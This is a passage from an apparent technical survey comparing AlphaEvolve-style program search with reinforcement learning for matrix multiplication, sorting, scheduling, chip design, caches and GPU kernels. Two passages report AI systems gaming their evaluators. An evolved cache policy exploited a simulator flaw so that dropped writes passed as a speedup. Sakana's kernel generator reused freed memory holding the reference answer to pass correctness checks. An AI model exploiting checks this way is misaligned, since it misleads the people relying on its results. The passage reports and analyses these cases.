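On these sizes, program search did at least as well as the reinforcement learning agent, and usually better. However, the table compares a 2025 system with results from 2022, and nobody retrained AlphaTensor for the comparison. The 14 records that AlphaEvolve broke came from Strassen, other mathematicians and specialized search methods, not from AlphaTensor. The 14 improvements also aren't all independent. Multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 one amounts to two 4×4 products, so lowering the 4×4 record from 49 to 48 multiplications also lowered the 4×8 record from 98 to 96.

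AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve searched different spaces. AlphaTensor could return only algorithms with whole-number weights, and its designers acknowledge that fixing the permitted values in advance may exclude efficient algorithms. AlphaEvolve's 48-step algorithm uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, so AlphaTensor, as its designers ran it, could not have found it. The program that AlphaEvolve started from already worked with complex numbers. Some of AlphaEvolve's advantage on this matrix size may therefore come from the numerical formulation that people chose, and not from the language model's edits.

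The clearest gain is the reduction in problem-specific engineering that Chen and Jiang point out. For some matrix sizes, though, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, such as an evolutionary approach to the decomposition itself.

### From 49 to 48

The saving of one multiplication grows when the method is applied recursively. Multiplying *n*×*n* matrices by repeatedly dividing them into a 4×4 grid of blocks takes *n*^(log₄49) multiplications with Strassen's method and *n*^(log₄48) with the new one, so the exponent falls from about 2.807 to 2.792. For two 4,096×4,096 matrices, which can be divided six times, the new method takes 48⁶ (12.2 billion) multiplications instead of 49⁶ (13.8 billion), a 12% reduction.

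The additions cancel this gain at any practical size. The published form of the 48-step method with the fewest operations needs about 7*n*^2.792 in total, while the equivalent form of Strassen's needs about 5*n*^2.807. The new method uses fewer operations only when *n*^0.0149 is greater than 7/5, which requires matrices with more than six billion rows. The result matters as mathematics, because algorithms of this kind had needed at least 49 steps for 56 years outside arithmetic modulo 2, but it doesn't speed up neural networks. AlphaTensor came closer to a practical speedup when its designers added measured running time to the reward. It then found 4×4 block algorithms that ran faster than Strassen's on a particular graphics processor and a particular TPU, though an algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

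There are also much older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, which Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote. Shmuel Winograd's method from 1968 rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 multiplications for the results and 16 for the corrections, 48 in all. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. These methods therefore fail when the entries are blocks, and they can't lower the exponent. The 49 and 48 in the comparison above are for methods that work on blocks.

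### Later improvements to the 48

One complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones, so AlphaEvolve's original algorithm was a poor way to multiply ordinary 4×4 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers within weeks. They relied on a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

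(*U*⁻¹*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*BW*) = *U*⁻¹(*AB*)*W*,

so a method can transform both inputs, multiply them and undo the transformation at the end. If the transformations are folded into the weights, the result is a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications.

The same symmetry can put complex numbers into an algorithm that doesn't need them. Dumas and colleagues show this with Strassen's seven products, where one such transformation introduces the square root of −1 into the formulas. They found a transformation that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's algorithm and leaves only fractions. The resulting algorithm works in any number system that allows division by 2, so it doesn't work modulo 2. They also removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's algorithm for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix in 63 multiplications.

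AlphaEvolve's claim to be the first to reach 48 multiplications also needs a qualification. Igor Kaporin had announced a similar complex-valued algorithm in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. He used a numerical method called nonlinear least squares. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) adds that his algorithm can't be converted to one without complex numbers, as Moran, Schwartz and Yuan showed in 2026. That makes AlphaEvolve's algorithm the more useful of the two. But a numerical search without a language model had evidently come very close, which again suggests that much of the success was due to the choice of formulation.

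Another competitor uses neither gradients nor a trained network. *Flip-graph search*, which Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced in 2022, starts from a correct algorithm and rewrites two of its patterns at a time. If two patterns share a list *u*, then

*u*⊗*v*⊗*w* + *u*⊗*v′*⊗*w′* = *u*⊗(*v* + *v′*)⊗*w* + *u*⊗*v′*⊗(*w′* − *w*).

The right-hand side still has two patterns, so this "flip" doesn't reduce their number. But after many random flips, two patterns may match in two of their three lists, and then they merge into one. Every step of this search gives a correct algorithm, whereas AlphaTensor has one only when a game ends with an empty cube.

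Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer multiplied 5×5 matrices modulo 2 in 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor. In early 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the search, a simple random walk, to algorithms with a particular symmetry and reached 93 for 5×5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. That was five fewer than AlphaTensor's reinforcement learning agent had needed, and AlphaEvolve equaled it with a language model a few months later. 5×5 is the largest square size that all three methods attempted.

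In their papers as revised in July 2026, Dumas and colleagues still give the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices as 47 modulo 2 and 48 for number systems that allow division by 2. Their recent work keeps the same count but reduces the rounding errors that build up when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. They started from their 2025 algorithm, used the symmetries again and took a random walk among equivalent versions. On one standard bound, the new version's error grows with matrix size as *n*^2.335, compared with *n*^2.628 for the 2025 version and *n*^2.772 for Strassen's method. Strassen's method is slightly better on a bound that depends on the largest entry of the input matrices, but the new version was almost always more accurate in tests on random matrices.

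### AlphaDev and short sorting routines

DeepMind applied a similar agent to sorting. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, optimized the routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists call these routines repeatedly, so removing a single instruction is worthwhile.

AlphaDev plays a game in which each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor operation, to the end of an unfinished program. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory and registers after running it on test inputs. The reward combines the correctness of the outputs with either the program's length or its measured speed. The learning method again comes from AlphaZero, and training took at most two days.

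| Routine | AlphaDev, instructions | Human benchmark, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

The standard routine for sorting three numbers, A, B and C, includes a step that computes the smallest of all three. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's routine saves an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B. The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's widely used standard library accepted them. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

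To test whether the task needed reinforcement learning, Mankowitz and colleagues also replaced it with a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. This search failed to find the best routines when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a near-optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length routines and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length routines, where the program has to branch and its length doesn't predict its speed well.

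This result bears on program search, which also starts from working code. Informal evidence suggests that a language model can find at least the simplest of these savings. Soon after AlphaDev's publication, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted that he had given GPT-4 the earlier assembly code for sorting three numbers, and that the model had identified the same superfluous instruction as AlphaDev. He knew that the code contained one, which makes the task much easier than finding out whether a shorter program exists. Mankowitz and colleagues had shown by enumerating some 10³² programs that 17 instructions is the minimum for that routine, so a longer search couldn't have shortened it further. The branching routines would be a harder test, since random search fell short of AlphaDev there even with a good starting program.

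## Google's data-center scheduler and TPU circuits

Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Since at least spring 2024, it has done this with the help of a short function written by AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose this function over a deep reinforcement learning approach, so Google was comparing the two methods for use in a working system, not only on a benchmark.

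### Stranded resources

Each job requires some processor cores and some memory. A machine with 48 gigabytes of free memory but no free core can't accept another job, so its memory is *stranded* until a running job ends. Free cores are stranded in the same way when a machine has no free memory.

Novikov and colleagues treat choosing a machine for each job as online vector bin packing. The problem is like FunSearch's bin packing, except that each job has two sizes, cores and memory, and must fit the machine in both.

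AlphaEvolve evolved only the function that ranks machines. Borg first works out which machines are able to run the job, then weighs the function's score along with other objectives. A bad function could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine where the job doesn't fit. This is the published function:

```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
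    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The variable names are misleading, because "residual" suggests what is left over. `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take. If *c* is that share and *m* is the same share for memory, the score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

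Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes, and two machines have room for it.

| | Free now | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 4 cores, 64 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −(1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.5 | 0 cores, 48 GB |
| Machine B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | 4 cores, 16 GB |

Machine B scores higher, so it gets the job. If an identical job arrives next, B's score of −4 still beats A's, and the job fills B exactly. This leaves machine A's four cores free for a job that needs a lot of memory. A rule that always chose the machine with the fewest free cores would have put the first job on A and stranded 48 gigabytes of memory there.

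The two ratios mostly determine the scores in this example. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of the free cores and the free memory, and it grows as the shares move apart. The terms *c* and *m* lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill. A third machine with 16 free cores and 64 free gigabytes would therefore score −2.5 and get the job. "Best fit" would instead fill the tightest machine first. That makes sense when the goal is to use few machines, but Google already has the machines and presumably cares more that each one can still accept a variety of jobs.

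### What the 0.7% measures

The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that replayed historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. The search started from the heuristic Borg was already using. Novikov and colleagues then tested the evolved function on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. It beat the old heuristic on them, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet.

Novikov and colleagues report that the new function frees stranded capacity equal to an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. This is a gain in usable capacity, not job speed, and it is measured against the old heuristic rather than a learned policy.

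Only Google has reported the 0.7% figure. Novikov and colleagues say that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't give the amount of stranded capacity before the change, the variation between data centers, or the method of comparison. Ordinary changes in the workload could easily hide a difference of 0.7% unless the old and new rules ran side by side. Google could run such a test, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

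The case against reinforcement learning is even harder to check. Novikov and colleagues give five reasons for choosing the evolved function. The first is better performance, but they publish no figures for it and don't describe the reinforcement learning approach, which could have been a carefully engineered agent or a quick prototype. The other four reasons, interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment, are easier to accept, at least for a function short enough to work out by hand. They could also have been enough to justify the choice if the two methods had scored about the same.

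The function replaced an older heuristic, though, and Google has not said that a learned policy ever ranked machines for Borg. Program search apparently kept Google from adopting reinforcement learning for this part of the scheduler, rather than replacing a reinforcement learning system already in use.

### Unneeded bits in a TPU circuit

Google trains its models on accelerators called TPUs. Engineers design a TPU's circuits by describing them in a language such as Verilog, which specifies the values that move between the chip's storage elements in each clock cycle. Synthesis software converts this description into logic gates, and later tools place the components on the chip and route the wires between them.

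Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimized heavily. The goal was to reduce area and power consumption without changing what the circuit computes. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google has not published the circuit, but a small example illustrates the idea:

```
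wire [7:0] sum = a + b;    // before: eight bits
wire [4:0] sum = a + b;    // after: five bits
```

If `a` and `b` are four-bit numbers, neither can exceed 15. Their sum is at most 30, which fits in five bits, so the top three wires of the first version always carry zero.

For this example, a computer could compare both versions on all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit inputs allow about 18 quintillion pairs, so chip designers commonly use software that proves two circuits agree on every input. Novikov and colleagues say only that a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" and that TPU designers confirmed this one was correct.

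Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the later synthesis tools also found this improvement by themselves, so the finished chip would probably have lacked those bits even without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve helped by making the change earlier and in the source code, where hardware engineers could read it. This was a useful trial of the method on real hardware code, but weak evidence that program search makes better chips.

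### Reinforcement learning for adders

NVIDIA's PrefixRL is a purpose-built RL optimizer for arithmetic circuits. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, used it to design adders. A circuit that adds two binary numbers has to work out whether a 1 carries into each position, which depends on all the lower positions. Let *x*₀ to *x*₃ stand for the carry information at four positions, and ∘ for the operation that combines neighboring stretches. The simplest circuit computes

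*y*₁ = *x*₁∘*x*₀,  *y*₂ = *x*₂∘*y*₁,  *y*₃ = *x*₃∘*y*₂.

This takes three operations, one after another. A faster circuit computes *x*₃∘*x*₂ at the same time as *y*₁, then combines the two to get *y*₃. It needs four operations but only two steps. Larger adders offer a huge number of such trade-offs between area and delay. A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer can include or omit an intermediate operation.

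In PrefixRL, the state is a grid showing which operations the circuit contains. Each action adds or deletes one operation, and a fixed procedure then adds or removes others to keep the circuit valid. The reward is the reduction in area and delay, measured after a synthesis tool optimizes the circuit. The network estimates the effects on area and delay separately, and a weight determines how much each counts. Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 different weights to get adders ranging from small to fast.

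At equal delay, the agent's 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less area than earlier designs, and its 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less. These maximum savings came at demanding speeds. For most speed targets, the 32-bit adders saved between 2% and 8%. Training for 64 bits took about five days on 14 GPUs because the agent needed around 500,000 steps and each circuit took more than half a minute to synthesize.

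Roy and colleagues also tried a reward that takes much less compute, a formula that estimates area and delay without synthesis. The resulting 32-bit adders beat all the published designs they were compared with on that formula, but after synthesis some of the older designs were both smaller and faster. The same problem affects AlphaEvolve's edits to Verilog. An evaluator that doesn't include the later tools can reward a change that those tools would have made anyway, or one that prevents them from making a better change.

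Google has not compared AlphaEvolve with PrefixRL, and the two systems did different tasks. PrefixRL chose an adder's structure from a fixed set of operations, while AlphaEvolve edited the code of an existing circuit. There is no obvious obstacle to a language model proposing adder structures too, and researchers have begun to try this. *PrefixAgent* (2025) applies a language model to the same kind of adder, and *RTLScout* (2026) uses agents to optimize a circuit's code and its synthesis together.

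### AlphaChip and the layout of chips

AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning system for chip design, works after synthesis. It places a chip's *macros*, which are large components such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid that divides the chip's surface. A good placement keeps the wires short and leaves enough room to route them.

Chip placement is hard to learn because a placement's quality becomes clear only when it is nearly complete. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many training examples. It proposes learning the reward from expert layouts, which would still be reinforcement learning rather than program search.

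Google has used AlphaChip in production. According to The Decoder, it placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says it has also produced layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor. The Stack reported in 2024 that its developers claim it takes hours to do what takes people weeks or months.

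Other researchers dispute how much of this success comes from reinforcement learning. A 2023 conference paper questioned AlphaChip's advantage over older methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the paper's experiments left out the pre-training that lets AlphaChip learn from earlier chips. They also said the experiments used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early.

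A later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) answers at least the first objection with tests that start from the pre-trained network Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds, still did better. On a design with 532 macros, it produced shorter wires in a fraction of the running time. Google's results on its unpublished TPU blocks could still be correct, but outsiders can't repeat them. If the critics are right, AlphaChip's strongest competitor is simulated annealing, which uses no language model.

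Google has not announced that AlphaEvolve has taken over AlphaChip's work, and AlphaEvolve's one documented TPU edit was made at an earlier stage of design than placement, the task AlphaChip handles. Researchers have also applied language models to placement. *See it to Place it* (2026) evolves macro placements with models that process images and text. *MacroAgent* (2026) has language-model agents design algorithms for the step that makes a rough placement legal, and *CoEvoP&R* (2026) uses language models to evolve the objective that a placement program optimizes.

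### Caches and databases

In a May 2026 post, a year after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Novikov and colleagues described it as a regular tool for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in the post that the new chips include a counterintuitive but efficient circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed. Google gives no measurements for this circuit, and it's unclear whether Dean meant the edit from 2025 or a different one.

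According to the post, AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies in two days, compared with months of human effort. A cache is a small, fast memory, and its replacement policy determines which data to discard when the cache is full. LRU, a common baseline, discards the data that has gone unused the longest.

The claim almost certainly refers to *ArchAgent* by Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), which describes a two-day search in nearly the same words. They used AlphaEvolve to write policies for a simulated processor and scored them by instructions completed per clock cycle. The search started from Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on a standard benchmark. On recorded Google workloads, however, Mockingjay made the simulated processor 9.5% slower than LRU did.

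AlphaEvolve removed Mockingjay's main parts and arrived at something close to SHiP, another existing policy. SHiP tracks which instructions tend to load data that the program will use again, and typically updates this record when data leaves the cache. The evolved policy updates it at every access, so it learns sooner. When the processor also loaded some data in advance, the evolved policy was 8.2% faster than LRU, and SHiP was 2.9% faster.

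Gupta and colleagues measured these gains in a simulator and don't report using the policy in a real chip. Their final test used longer runs of the same 11 workloads as the search. SHiP and Mockingjay were not designed for those workloads, so part of the evolved policy's lead may come from specialization. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, an 18-day search improved on Mockingjay by only 0.9%. Humans designed both SHiP and Mockingjay, so neither result shows that evolutionary search outperforms reinforcement learning.

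The two days don't include all the human work. The policy could use at most 48 kilobytes to store its own records, but the evaluator couldn't measure this reliably, so people had to check it. They also had to find out why the winning policies worked and whether engineers could build them.

One early policy exploited a flaw in the simulator used to evaluate it. The simulator couldn't correctly handle data that skipped this cache on its way to main memory, and the compiler had removed the check for such cases to make the simulator run faster. The policy sent writes past the cache, and the simulator dropped them along with the memory traffic they should have caused, so the policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. A real processor would have lost the data, but the simulator only replayed recorded instructions and never checked whether the program's results were right.

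*ArchAgent v2* (2026) moves on to data prefetching, the task of guessing what a program will need next.

The other new production result in Google's post is for Spanner, its distributed database. Databases of this type first write new data to small files and later merge those files into larger ones, so they write the same data to storage several times. *Write amplification* is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that control the merging, and Google reports that write amplification fell by 20%. Merging less often can reduce writing but slow down reading, because the database must check more files. Google reports no figure for reading speed, so the overall benefit is unknown.

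### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Google's service sends candidate programs to the customer, who runs the evaluator on their own machines and sends back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

The announcement includes these customer claims:

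| Customer | Task | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Training a large model | Twice the speed, after nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks |
| FM Logistic | Warehouse routes | 10.4% improvement, saving over 15,000 km of staff travel |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand for 28 days | Over 5% less forecast error, after about 200 iterations |
| Kinaxis | Forecasting for supply chains | Over 22% better accuracy and 90% less running time, in early tests |

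Google published all of these claims to sell the service. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that the announcement includes no independent benchmarks or prices. The announcement also omits how many early customers tried the system without success, so a new customer can't use the table to judge what to expect.

The release of AlphaEvolve makes program search available to companies that could not have built an AlphaTensor or an AlphaChip. They still have to write an evaluator that captures everything they care about, and InfoQ warns that the search will exploit whatever the evaluator leaves out. None of the customers in the announcement says that AlphaEvolve replaced a reinforcement learning agent. They used it mainly to improve conventional software and the training of ordinary predictive models.

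## GPU kernels: language models, autotuners and learned cost models

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or another accelerator. Training a large model runs the same few kernels repeatedly, so a small speedup in one can save a lot of money. Kernels also suit program search because a computer can time each candidate and compare its output with a known answer. The established alternative to language-model search for kernels is usually an *autotuner* rather than reinforcement learning. Autotuners search over numerical settings of code whose structure is fixed, often using a model that predicts running times.

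### Why one multiplication can run at many speeds

Accelerators calculate much faster than they fetch data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's TPU v5e can do 197 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but reads only 820 billion bytes a second from its main memory. A kernel that does fewer than about 240 operations per byte is therefore limited by how fast the chip can read data.

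*Tiling* reduces the waiting. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4×4 matrices, A and B, and computes the 16 entries of the result one at a time. Each entry needs a row of A and a column of B, which is eight numbers, so the kernel loads 128 in all.

The kernel can instead compute the result in 2×2 tiles. For the top-left tile, it loads the top two numbers in A's first column and the first two in B's first row. It multiplies each number from A by each number from B, which gives one product for each entry in the tile. It then repeats this with the second column and row, the third, and the fourth, finishing the tile's four entries after 16 loads. All four tiles take 64 loads, half as many as before, for the same 64 multiplications.

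A single 4×4 tile would take only 32 loads. But the chip's small, fast memory has to hold both the unfinished entries and the numbers just loaded, which is 24 numbers for a 4×4 tile and eight for a 2×2 tile. If the memory has room for only ten numbers, the kernel has to use the 2×2 tile.

For *n*×*n* matrices, tiles of size *t*×*t* cut the number of loads from 2*n*³ to 2*n*³/*t*. With 16-bit numbers this gives *t*/2 operations per byte, so by this simple count a TPU v5e needs tiles about 480 wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. But larger tiles can waste work. If a matrix has 600 rows and each tile covers 512, the second row of tiles is mostly empty, and a kernel that pads it with zeros does the work of 1,024 rows. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices as well as on the chip.

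The other main technique is *fusion*. Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a long list and then replaces negative results with zero. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole list. A single fused kernel reads and writes it once, which takes about half the time because the arithmetic is quick compared with reading and writing.

### Autotuners and learned cost models

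An autotuner starts from a template that an engineer has written, such as this one for matrix multiplication:

```
for each tile of C, TILE_M by TILE_N:
    for each slice of A and B, TILE_K wide:
        load the slices, multiply them, add to the tile
    write the tile to main memory
```

The autotuner tries values for the three tile sizes and for other settings, such as how many steps of a loop to write out in full (*unrolling*). Every combination of values computes the same product, so only the speed changes. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and at one second per measurement, testing them all for one matrix shape on one chip takes more than a day.

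AutoTVM, added to the open-source compiler TVM in 2018, measures far fewer versions by using a *learned cost model*. It times a small batch of versions and trains a model to predict which versions will be fast, based on features of the code such as the length of each loop and the memory it accesses. Simulated annealing then searches using these predictions instead of measurements. AutoTVM times only the most promising versions on the accelerator and adds the results to the model's training data.

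AutoTVM can't go beyond its template, so if the engineer didn't provide for fusion, no choice of tile sizes will add it. Ansor, a successor from 2020, has no handwritten templates. It applies rules to the mathematical definition of an operation to derive many possible loop structures, including fused ones. It fills in the tile sizes at random, then improves the complete programs by evolutionary search. Mutation and crossover, rather than a language model, produce the new programs, and a learned cost model scores them quickly.

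Ansor's rules rearrange a given calculation. They don't replace it with another algorithm that has the same output, or drop a step that is unnecessary for the particular data. Ansor could make such a change only if its rules already included it. Chameleon, also from 2020, used reinforcement learning to choose which versions to try, but AutoTVM and Ansor worked without it.

### AlphaEvolve's tiling rule and FlashAttention edits

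Because the best tile sizes depend on the matrix shape, an autotuner has to run again whenever the shape changes. Novikov and colleagues point out that this interrupts model development. The alternative is a heuristic that returns tile sizes immediately for any shape, but writing a good one requires detailed knowledge of the chip, the compiler and the surrounding operations.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve to write such a heuristic for an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The multiplication code stayed fixed, so a bad heuristic could slow the kernel but couldn't make it return a wrong answer. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes for the search, timing every candidate on real TPUs, and the other half to test whether the resulting heuristic worked on new shapes.

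With the evolved heuristic, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time. Google uses the heuristic in production. Engineering time fell from several months to days according to the white paper, but from weeks to days according to the public announcement by Novikov and colleagues.

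The 23% gain is over an expert heuristic. Google hasn't published how close the evolved rule comes to the tiles an autotuner would find for each shape. An autotuner with enough time might well do better on any single shape, but the evolved rule needs no further search when the model changes.

AlphaEvolve could make a wider range of changes to FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a language model compares each part of a text with the others. FlashAttention computes these comparisons in tiles, which avoids writing the full table of them to main memory. Google's compiler, XLA, turns the kernel and the code around it into a series of intermediate versions, each closer to machine instructions. Engineers normally read these versions only for debugging. AlphaEvolve edited them directly, for one configuration of one model running on GPUs.

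The white paper reports that the kernel became 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The announcement gives "up to" 32.5% for the kernel. The compiler had already heavily optimized the baseline code. Unlike new tile sizes, these edits could have changed the kernel's output, so the evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Novikov and colleagues suggest building such improvements into compilers, which would make them available beyond this configuration.

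### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that most later work on language models and kernels uses. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. The language model receives the PyTorch code and tries to write a faster replacement. The evaluator compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and then times both.

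The score is called *fast*ₚ:

*fast*ₚ = (number of tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is above *p*) / (number of tasks),

where the speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Suppose a model attempts four tasks. One kernel is wrong, and the others run at 0.8, 1.2 and 3 times PyTorch's speed. Then *fast*₀ is 75%, *fast*₁ is 50% and *fast*₂ is 25%. *Fast*₀ simply measures correctness, because any correct kernel has a speedup above zero.

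PyTorch's default *eager* mode, which runs each operation separately as the program reaches it, can serve as a baseline. So can its compiler, `torch.compile`, which looks at the whole sequence first and fuses what it can. In February 2025 the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with one attempt at each task, beat eager PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3. It beat `torch.compile` on 38% of Level 1 tasks. The compiler isn't always the harder baseline because it adds a fixed overhead to every run, which can outweigh its benefits on small operations.

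Ouyang and colleagues also showed that kernel writing benefits from a search loop. When models could revise their kernels after seeing error messages and timings, the best *fast*₁ scores rose from 12%, 36% and 12% on Levels 1, 2 and 3 to 43%, 72% and 18%. Repeated sampling without feedback also helped, raising DeepSeek V3's score on Level 2 from 4% to 37% when the best of 100 attempts counted.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and its correction

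The same month, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over both native and compiled PyTorch kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange presented the released kernels as a "verified" dataset.

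Outsiders who examined the kernels couldn't reproduce the speedups. By February 24 Sakana had admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Hackster* quotes the statement in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Such an exploit can work when the evaluator computes the right answer first and then frees the memory that held it. A kernel can then request a block of the same size, get the memory that still holds the answer, and return that answer without calculating anything.

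Seven months later a team at Sakana published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team first ran a new evolutionary loop on Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 once they removed the tasks with known flaws, such as needlessly slow reference code or outputs that barely change with the input. Much of the loop's large initial lead over Kevin-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, also came from the flawed tasks.

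Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input settings and starting values, and times it in more than one way. The benchmark also covers the backward pass, which computes how to change a network's weights during training. On the new tasks, the evolutionary loop produced forward-pass kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch, with smaller gains on the backward pass. These speedups are useful but far smaller than originally claimed, and eager mode is a fairly easy baseline for fused kernels to beat.

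### What the baseline leaves out

Correct kernels can also look faster than they are. NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices quickly. In TF32 mode, these units accept ordinary 32-bit numbers and round them slightly. One line of code turns this mode on in PyTorch, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off. A generated kernel that merely calls NVIDIA's own library with TF32 on can therefore appear several times faster than PyTorch.

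Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, turned the mode on for the baseline. They also tested each kernel on inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth as large or negative, because KernelBench's usual test values are all small and positive. GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models. Its kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of eager PyTorch under the standard rules, but only 0.88 times under the new ones. Under the new rules, its kernels were still faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but slowdowns on other tasks outweighed those gains.

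Most of the fall came from the change to the baseline. On Level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 times to 0.88, and the additional inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, the same model reached 1.63 times on Level 2. A model can therefore score well or poorly on the same tasks depending on the number format and one line of baseline code.

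Each model wrote five independent kernels per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted, so these results don't show how well program search does. Zhang and colleagues expect revising kernels over several rounds to improve both correctness and speed, but they also expect `torch.compile` to be a harder baseline than eager mode on Levels 2 and 3.

Other recent benchmarks avoid the problem by using different standards. *FastKernels* (2026) compares generated kernels with those in leading software for running models in production. SOL-ExecBench (2026) scores them against the theoretical speed limit of NVIDIA's B200 chip, which doesn't depend on any software.

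### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses program search on its own advertising models. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026) describes a system that writes kernels for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, the company's own accelerator. Most of the kernels are in Triton, a language that works on all three.

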